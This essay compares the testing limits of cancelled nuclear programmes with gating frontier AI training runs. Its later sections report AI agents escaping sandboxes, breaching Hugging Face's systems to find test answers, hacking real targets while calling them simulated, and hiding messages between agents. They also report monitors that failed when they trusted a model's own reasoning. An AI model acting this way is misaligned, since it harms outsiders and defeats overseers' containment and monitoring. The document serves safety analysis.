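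Nobody could crash a heavily used flight reactor on purpose to check those estimates. Engineers could study parts of such an accident on the ground, as Rover's engineers did, and planners could choose remote bases and routes over the sea. But a bomber that had to avoid populated areas would have been less useful, and the shielding made it heavy and slow. According to Herken, Congress heard that a crash site would become "uninhabitable", and the Air Force advertised for pilots past the age of having children.

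President John F. Kennedy gave cost and poor military prospects as his reasons for ending the nuclear aircraft programme, and did not mention the risk of a crash. In a message to Congress on the defence budget on 28 March 1961, he said that the government had spent nearly 15 years and about $1 billion on the project, and that the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote". Reaching a first experimental flight would have cost at least another $1 billion. He stopped work on the engines and the airframe but kept some research on reactors and high-temperature materials.

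In 1963, federal auditors at the GAO put the total cost of the nuclear aircraft programme at a little over $1 billion and criticised the government for repeatedly changing its goals and emphasis. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney were developing two different kinds of engine, while officials disagreed about whether to fly an aircraft early or first build a reactor good enough for an operational bomber. The government built a large shielded hangar in Idaho, but it never built the accompanying runway, and no aircraft arrived.

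The main recorded reasons for ending the bomber programme therefore do not include a crash, the failure that could not be tested safely. The risk of a crash may still have added to the costs and restrictions that made the bomber unattractive. But by 1961 ballistic missiles and aircraft that refuelled in mid-air could already do much of the bomber's work, and the nuclear engines were still not good enough. Those problems could have ended the programme even if a crash had been harmless.

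### Orion and the test ban

Project Orion's engineers faced a legal barrier as well as a technical one. General Atomic began the work in California in 1958, with the weapons designer Ted Taylor in charge and the physicist Freeman Dyson among the main scientists. Their ship would throw small nuclear bombs behind it and explode them one after another. Each blast would strike a thick plate at the back, and shock absorbers would turn the blows into a steady push. In principle, this could carry thousands of tonnes to other planets.

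Orion's engineers could test the basic motion with ordinary explosives. In November 1959 a model about one metre across rose 56 metres over the California coast on a series of chemical charges. The flight showed that a vehicle could fly stably on repeated explosions, but not whether a full-size plate would survive hundreds of nuclear blasts, or what would happen if a bomb went off late or in the wrong place. A failure late in the launch might also drop the damaged ship and its remaining bombs back to Earth.

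Even a successful ground launch of Orion would have done harm, because every explosion in the atmosphere would have added to the fallout. Dyson's widely quoted estimate was that each launch would eventually cause between 0.1 and 1 cancer deaths. Fallout from the weapons tests of the time was much greater, which made Orion's share look small. But the estimate was for a launch that went as planned, and did not include the harm from an accident. Engineers could have reduced the fallout by using a conventional rocket to lift the ship above most of the atmosphere before setting off the first bomb.

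That change did not exempt the ship from the 1963 treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water for any purpose. The treaty therefore prohibited both a test flight and the journeys the ship was meant to make. Engineers could still explode a single bomb underground and measure its effect on a sample of the plate, but they could not legally test the whole ship. Amending the treaty would have needed American, Soviet and British consent.

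Dyson, who supported the treaty and testified for it in the Senate, explained Orion's end in *Death of a Project*, published in *Science* in 1965. He held four groups responsible: the Defense Department, the leaders of NASA, the promoters of the test ban, and scientists in general. The Defense Department had looked for a military use and found no convincing one. NASA was committed to other rockets and did not want to take on a vehicle full of bombs. Most scientists knew little about the project, partly because much of it was secret, and had no strong reason to defend it.

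Dyson, who had helped to design Orion, called its end the first time in modern history that "a major expansion of human technology has been suppressed for political reasons". That description understates the case for caution. A space programme that needed hundreds of bombs for each launch would have complicated any attempt to control nuclear weapons, regardless of how much fallout it produced.

The timing suggests that the treaty alone was not enough to end Orion. The Air Force kept funding the work for more than a year afterwards and wanted NASA to share the cost. When NASA declined, the Air Force withdrew its money, and the project ended in 1965. If either had urgently needed the ship, it could have pressed for an amendment or paid for more underground tests. But the treaty made the project much harder to continue, and left supporters asking for money to develop a ship that nobody could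 lawfully fly.

The lack of a way to test mattered more for Orion than for the other two cancelled programmes. Orion also shows that a law can prevent tests that are technically possible. Engineers knew how to set off a series of bombs behind a plate, but governments had decided that the harm from nuclear explosions in the open was no longer acceptable.

### A gate that worked

Project Rover is a better precedent for a deliberate safety stop. Harold Finger banned hot runs after vibration broke up the Kiwi-B4A reactor in November 1962. Norris Bradbury, the Los Alamos director, objected but could not overrule him.

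Kennedy set a second condition for going ahead. He visited the Nevada test site a week after the accident, and soon afterwards told reporters that he would wait for successful reactor tests before putting more money into flight. The rest of the programme therefore did not continue at full speed during Finger's stop on the assumption that the fault would be easy to fix.

The gate met most of the criteria for a good gate. Engineers could look for the cause safely with cold gas tests instead of hot runs. No reactor had yet flown, so stopping exposed nobody to a new danger. The condition for reopening the gate was also clear enough, since engineers had to explain the vibration and show that a changed design prevented it. In May 1964 a redesigned reactor, Kiwi-B4D, ran at full power without the damaging vibration. A nozzle leak cut the run short, but another reactor ran at high power for about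 eight minutes that August.

Bradbury had reason to fear that the stop would end the programme. The government cancelled Rover's planned flight test in December 1963, while hot runs were still suspended, although budget pressure also counted against it. Ground work continued for another nine years. If Finger had allowed another hot run too early, he might have lost a second reactor to the same fault and strengthened the case for ending the whole programme.

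This gate left some questions about flight open. Engineers still needed a way to break up a used reactor before it could fall back to Earth in large radioactive pieces. According to *Proceedings Aerospace Nuclear Safety*, they fired an explosive projectile from a tank gun into a full-size model of the engine to see whether they could shatter the core from inside. They could develop much of the destruction system this way, without a nuclear reaction, but they would have found it much harder to confirm that the fragments from a used core would be small enough to burn up or stay aloft during a real re-entry.

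### Russia's Burevestnik

Russia has pursued a weapon much like Pluto. President Vladimir Putin announced Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, in March 2018 and said it could defeat American missile defences. Scientific American reported that the Pentagon already knew of a test and believed the missile had recently crashed in the Arctic. Lyman thought Russia was partly responding to the United States' withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences.

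The programme has probably already killed people. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose to as much as 16 times its normal level. Rosatom said that its staff had been working on an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled engine. That October a US State Department official said instead that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered missile, which had been on the seabed since a failed test the year before.

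If the American account is right, the accident happened while the Russians were trying to bring a missile up from the water. Pluto's planners had hoped to avoid that stage, so Hesse and Standefer meant to abandon their missiles in deep water. A plan for a hazardous flight test has to cover recovery and disposal as carefully as the flight.

Russia resumed testing and in October 2025 announced the missile's first long flight. General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff, told Putin that it had covered 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. Norwegian intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, and Norway's radiation authority reported no unusual readings. Gerasimov's figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly a quarter of Pluto's planned speed. A slower missile needs much less power, so the flight does not show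 that Pluto would have worked. Putin told officials to begin preparing facilities to deploy the Russian missile.

Burevestnik is the clearest evidence against the claim that there is nowhere to flight-test a nuclear-powered missile. Russia found a remote range and accepted the risk, including to neighbouring countries that had no say in the tests. Russia also thought it had more to gain than the United States did in 1964, because it feared missile defences might one day stop its ballistic missiles.

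### How much untestability mattered

| Programme | What happened | Main reason on record | Part played by an untestable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomber | Kennedy ended development in 1961 | No useful aircraft in prospect after about $1 billion | Absent from his stated reasons |
| Pluto | The AEC and the Air Force cancelled it in 1964 | No military requirement | Contributory |
| Orion | The Air Force stopped paying for it in 1965 | No agreed mission, and NASA would not share the cost | Contributory, mainly through the test ban |
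| Rover after Kiwi-B4A | Finger barred hot runs until engineers found the cause | An unexplained failure | Absent, because a safe test existed |
| Burevestnik | Russia continued | A wish to defeat missile defences | Not enough to stop it |

The inability to test failures safely contributed to two of the three cancellations but was not clearly decisive in any of them. A lack of safe test facilities may have similarly contributed to the ends of Timberwind and DRACO. Five programmes are too few to establish a general rule, and officials may have had concerns they did not record.

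The American programmes ended when their sponsors no longer wanted the result enough to pay for the next step. Loss of interest is a weak safeguard when sponsors expect large benefits, as Burevestnik's do. Finger's gate depended less on sponsors losing interest, because he had the authority to stop a programme that its laboratory wanted to continue.

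## Whether a training run's worst failures can be tested in a sandbox

Unlike Pluto's sponsors, AI companies have not lost interest in what they are building, so a decision to stop a training run has to rest more heavily on evidence of danger. Developers gather much of that evidence in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what software or a model can reach, so the same environment has to both host the test and contain any failure.

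### How training can cause harm

Developers first train a large AI model to predict text, which involves no actions in the outside world. They then use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model tries actions, often with access to tools and code, and the training software rewards good results. During this stage, models work as *agents*, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step, and developers also teach them to respect limits. So for part of a *frontier training run* (the training of a model expected to match or exceed the most capable in existence), a powerful model is running code before it has finished learning what it must not do.

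Badly designed tasks add to the danger, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including cheating. On 8 May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. OpenAI says it did not mean to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get internet access and failed, but by 26 May other agents had gained it.

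Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in the training of its model Claude Mythos 5. It found that the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that its surroundings were simulated in about 0.025% of RL episodes, or about 250 in every million. In some of these episodes, the model guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts.

The websites in those tasks were mock-ups, so the model was right and nobody was harmed. But Anthropic thinks models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Using a sandbox protects outsiders during training, but it may make the model more dangerous if it reaches a real system.

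### The worst credible failure

The worst credible failure of a frontier training run is that the model gains lasting access to computers outside its developer's reach. This could be very hard to reverse, because software can be copied and nobody could be sure of having found every copy. In that respect it resembles a self-propagating gene drive more than a reactor accident. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed a closely related danger, "rogue deployment", at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

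No publicly known incident has gone that far. Among its own incidents, Anthropic found no case of a model copying itself out or pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task. The failure is still credible in the sense used here, because nobody can yet rule it out for stronger models.

Developers can break this failure into a chain of events, as reactor engineers do, and look for a test of each link.

| Link in the failure | Feasible test | What the test leaves open |
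|---|---|---|
| The model tries to exceed its limits | Tasks it cannot complete honestly | Whether it would behave the same way if it did not suspect a test |
| It leaves the sandbox | A deliberately weak sandbox inside a stronger one | Whether the stronger one would hold a more capable model |
| Nobody stops it in time | Replaying past incidents to monitoring software | Whether the software would catch a model that had learned to mislead it |
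| It keeps running beyond its developer's reach | A simulated outside network | Whether real companies and governments could find and remove it |

This table shows all three obstacles to safe testing. A weaker model may not have the failure, a real escape would itself be the accident, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Nobody can safely run the whole sequence, so developers have to infer the result from tests of the separate steps.

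### The first-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that safe results from weaker AI systems cannot be trusted to hold for more powerful ones. If a system turns against people but is too weak to win, its developers can study what went wrong and try again. If it is able to win, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to get the first such system right using methods they have tested only on weaker ones.

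Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test extensively on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. Parnas had made a similar objection to missile-defence software. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the system itself changes once it could defeat its developers. It then has options that weaker models never had, so its earlier good behaviour may show only that it had no better choice.

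Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the use of human feedback to train AI models, answered an earlier version of the argument in his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people can learn useful things from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build small examples of the failures they fear and test which remedies work, as in other fields of engineering. He thought the larger difficulty was institutional, because nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they go ahead.

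The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest, but they disagree about how much changes at the line between weaker and stronger models. If stronger models fail for the same reasons as weaker ones, practice on the weaker ones is valuable. If a new process begins at that line, as one did in the SPERT-I reactor between one test and the next, a long series of reassuring results could end without warning. Evidence from recent models gives some support to each view.

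### What weaker models reveal

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a new model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying when it met a restriction. In one case it spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox to post results on a public website. Earlier models had given no warning of this behaviour because they usually stopped at restrictions and returned to the user. Evaluations designed for shorter tasks had not revealed it either.

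The same episode supports Christiano's view, because the failure was mild and OpenAI learned from it. The company stopped internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examined whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited use and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

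Anthropic's comparison of eight models, ordered roughly from oldest to newest, also makes it hard to trust a simple trend. One test was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The other was a set of ordinary coding jobs that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary.

| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in the coding jobs |
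|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Nobody would have predicted 82% for the fifth model from the first four. The coding jobs would have been an even worse guide, since the figure for Opus 4.8 was the lowest up to that point. But weaker models did show the same kinds of failure, unlike the milder tests at SPERT-I. The rates also fell again in later models.

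These percentages are useful mainly for comparing models, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. Anthropic also warns against relying on the exact ranking.

A choice Anthropic made during training may partly explain the high figure for Mythos 5. The company had built a few training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that it could not finish a job. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and chose the second, partly because its employees found it much more usable. Safety tests at the time showed only a small difference, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

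In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed the model's RL training from a halfway point with more of these tasks. It then scored how far the model twisted evidence to justify what it wanted to do, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that developers can reduce a known fault. It is also evidence that their tests didn't show how much the fault mattered until it had caused trouble elsewhere.

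### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models were trying to score well on the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

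The breach followed two months of milder failures. Around 26 May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. The staff on duty traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken over an internal service, and they shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, after repairs, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the breach two days later.

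OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also describes them. This sequence gives some support to the expectation that small failures come before large ones. But the warnings helped very little, because nobody responsible for the response understood how they fitted together. The episode fits both Christiano's hope about learning from failure and his worry about institutions.

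The repairs also left a problem that stronger containment could not have fixed. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents had unintended internet access and were leaving messages for one another. When the tests resumed, agents using that model found a new way to pass messages, a habit they may have learned in training. If so, the earlier containment failure had changed the model as well as exposing outsiders to risk, and closing the original gap did not undo that change.

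Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood Research, an outside group that examined the breach, attributed it to score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme. That makes the worst credible failure seem further off, since a model pursuing only a high score has little to gain by staying hidden after the test ends. But it offers little reassurance about containment, because the sandbox failed against a model that was only trying to pass.

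### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models reached the internet without forcing their way out.

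Counting each incident once gives a rate of

3 / 141,006 ≈ 1 in 47,000

To find the 95% upper bound, suppose that the expected number of incidents in a sample of this size is *m*. The chance of seeing three or fewer is then e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *m* ≈ 7.75, so the upper bound is

7.75 / 141,006 ≈ 1 in 18,000

This calculation treats the runs as independent and alike, which they were not. The same outside partner had built all the environments involved, and four of the six runs repeated one exercise. The count was also too low. While preparing records for METR, Anthropic found a further set of runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts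 is about 1 in 120 million. That rate is about 2,600 times lower than the first only because the larger search included much other activity, such as training tasks and tests unrelated to hacking.

A change in the test conditions can move the figure just as far in the other direction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, almost 5,000 times the share of runs in Anthropic's first review, although the two counts used different definitions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol.

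None of these rates limits how often the worst credible failure could occur, because none of the incidents was an example of it. The review found no case of a model gaining lasting access outside its developer's reach. By the rule of three, zero cases in 141,006 runs would give an upper bound of about 1 in 47,000. That bound would be far too weak for a training run, since a million episodes at that rate would include about 21 such failures. It would also apply only to failures that a search of transcripts could find, and only to the models Anthropic tested, under the same conditions, so it would not cover a stronger model.

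### Whether better walls would be enough

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents don't prove that containment is impossible, because people had made a configuration mistake, and they can check for such mistakes. UK AISI takes a similar view of its own tests. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

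The Hugging Face breach is harder to explain in this way. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models from the internet, but the models defeated the controls by finding previously unknown flaws. Developers could remove more of these routes by cutting every connection, but they would learn less. The AI Security Institute, for example, had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. The builders of the first atomic bomb faced the same choice between containment and learning when deciding whether to use their steel vessel.

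Monitoring software provides a second barrier, and Anthropic tested several kinds against its incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But one that reviewed completed work flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results. Developers can use that result to improve the monitor, but any safeguard that relies on what a model writes about itself is likely to have the same weakness.

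### Tests that a model can recognise

Better containment would not solve *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A clean result shows much less when a model often considers that it might be in a test. If a model behaves well in 1,000 test cases, the rule of three suggests that its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. But if in 960 of those cases it considered that it might be in a test, only 40 show no sign of suspicion, and those 40 alone put the upper bound at about 7%. The right bound could be lower, because a model may consider the possibility and behave as it would anyway, or higher, because a model does not always write down what it has noticed.

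The same doubt applies to the most striking improvement in Anthropic's results. In the coding jobs, Mythos 5 tried to leave the sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Training may have worked, the newer model may have been better at spotting the test, or both. Anthropic is cautious about how far its simulation results apply to the real world.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they knew someone was evaluating them. Some of Anthropic's evidence favours training, since behaviour improved when its experiment with the extra tasks changed the training. But Anthropic measured that improvement in simulations too.

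A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Volkswagen's cars polluted less during emissions tests, but in Anthropic's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 behaved worst when it said that nothing around it was real. In every run where it did severe harm, it had described at least part of its surroundings as fake. A developer might conclude that the test exaggerated the danger, assuming that the model would have held back in the real world.

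Two further investigations make that conclusion hard to accept. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the institute's exercise in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies and recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

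Anthropic reached a similar view by rerunning Claude from different points in the July incident and editing its input. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Claude more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and later said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

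The reruns also weakened one of the more hopeful findings. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had identified its target as real and stopped without being told to. When Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in the incident, it continued the attack more often than not, so the original stop may have been luck. A single run, good or bad, is weak evidence of how a system will behave if it can act differently each time.

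Developers can still make progress against failures they know about, because each failure they find becomes a test for the next model. Anthropic has reported substantial improvement on older tests in which models resorted to blackmail, but the same article describes newer problems, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program. Failures that nobody has thought to test for are harder to address. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the July incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules.

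### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claims, among other things, that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment, meaning a disposition to act against the developer's wishes, is very unlikely. The second claim rests partly on experience with earlier Claude models. The limitations it lists include two of the three obstacles to a safe test: abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and evaluation awareness could be more common than Anthropic believes.

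In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models had limited capabilities than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

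METR's reason matters more for a decision about the next training run than its conclusion does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a one in ten chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a one in ten chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it, and a one in 1,000 chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If these are independent, the total risk is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

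Now suppose that a later model is certainly capable enough, while the developer's care and the quality of its tests stay the same. The risk rises to 1 in 100, because most of the safety came from the low chance that the model was capable enough. This kind of safety argument stops holding as models improve, so developers need to check it again before applying it to a stronger model.

Some evidence suggests that the margin is already shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Passing a warning threshold makes limited capability a less dependable defence for later models, though it is not itself a catastrophe.

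Developers would then have to rely more on training and oversight. Training has greatly improved some measured behaviour, though the measurements come from tests that models increasingly recognise. Oversight may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model, such as how much its written reasoning reveals. Many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

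## Putting gates and halts on an AI training run

If limited capability is becoming a weaker guarantee of safety, developers need other reasons to let a training run continue, and a dependable way to stop it when those reasons no longer hold. OpenAI stopped or held back some of its most advanced work several times in 2026. It published what prompted each stop and much of what it changed before restarting, so readers can see in fair detail how a gate on a training run works and where it can fail.

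### What triggers the gate

OpenAI's August slowdown followed a test result. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical, the top level on OpenAI's scale, roughly means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal safety policy, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of such a model during development, even if nobody plans to release it. OpenAI rightly accepted the burden of proof, applying this rule because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold.

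OpenAI stopped only part of its training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller ones to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Some Astra training continued because it already met the new security requirements. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold, but a requirement for sufficient safeguards allows work that has them to continue.

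Incidents triggered the other stops. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The next serious escape came on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent in training that was meant to search an offline copy of the web. The agent found a hole in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

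A test result can stop a training run before anyone is harmed, but by then the model already has the dangerous capability. An incident stops it even later. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. A scheduled check like this is the most useful of the three triggers for a failure that might arrive without warning.

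Alarms work only where there is a monitor. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored frontier RL runs and its staff's use of models, and did not cover every run that used tools. The Hugging Face breach came from a cybersecurity test. By August the company required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The monitoring has several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more compute. One stage would not be enough because serious misbehaviour is rare, so false alarms would far outnumber true ones. Suppose 250 in every million episodes are bad, the rate Anthropic found for one kind of misbehaviour in the training of Mythos 5. A detector that caught 95% of them but also flagged 1% of harmless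 episodes would raise about 240 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. If an investigator then kept 95% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, staff would see about 225 true alarms and 100 false ones. Without the second stage, a rule that paused training at every unexplained alarm would keep it paused almost all the time.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing power used to run models rather than train them). If total inference compute is fixed, that leaves about 83% for the work itself. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, so constant monitoring may be the greater burden, even though pauses attract more attention.

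### What evidence opens it

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument for deploying a system, but OpenAI's September guidelines apply it earlier, to a training run whose model the company may never release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

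According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, developers should provide evidence about the training, the containment and the monitoring. They should search their training tasks for ones that reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. They should keep attacking their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of every agent's actions. The monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

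The September escape shows how a safety case can fail. In its incident report, which IANS quoted, OpenAI said it had assumed that the agent had no way onto the live internet, and that its monitors would notice if the agent found one. The agent did find one, and the monitors noticed. If other runs relied on the same network controls, their safety cases failed at the same time, although nothing had visibly gone wrong in them. Pausing those runs was therefore sensible, and the September guidelines call for a plan to pause runs immediately whenever a new problem might invalidate their safety case.

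Beijing Business Today reported that the agent escaped even though its training had already penalised this kind of escape. That is a reason to give little weight to the training part of a safety case until there is better evidence for it. OpenAI seems to agree. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's November safety document, OpenAI says it cannot yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm during research and relies mainly on containment and monitoring at that stage.

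OpenAI tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Engineers can repair the weaknesses that successful attacks expose, but failed attacks are less informative because a training run is supposed to produce a model more capable than the attackers. Developers can narrow this gap by repeating the attacks with new versions of the model as training proceeds, but each version's full ability will still first be tested in containment that only weaker models have attacked.

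### Who can refuse

Under the September guidelines, someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. According to 卜, each of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

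Giving several reviewers a veto helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, at least one will spot it seven times in eight. If they read the same document and trust the same tests, they may miss it together, and the chance that at least one spots it could stay close to one half. The written dissent is therefore probably the most valuable part of the procedure. It resembles Ord and his colleagues' proposal to have one team estimate a risk while another argues that the danger is real.

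*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's earlier rules, argued for going further by requiring four groups to all approve continuing past a checkpoint and giving each a button to stop work at once in an emergency. The commentary cites the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example of what this could prevent, since the engineers could advise against launching but could not veto it. OpenAI's September guidelines are closer to this proposal than its Preparedness Framework is, because the framework's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations.

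But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the heads of research are also responsible for making research progress. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, and the guidelines say auditors should have enough access to check whether a safety case is valid. Neither arrangement gives an outsider the power that Harold Finger had when he refused to let Los Alamos run another Kiwi reactor. An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it, but would need someone inside the company to act on it.

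### How fast a run can stop

In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If the monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

On 20 September the monitors met their deadline. According to 日本時事新聞, they detected the escape within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the August rule applied to this alert, OpenAI took about five times as long as the rule allowed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed, so at least part of the delay may have had a technical cause.

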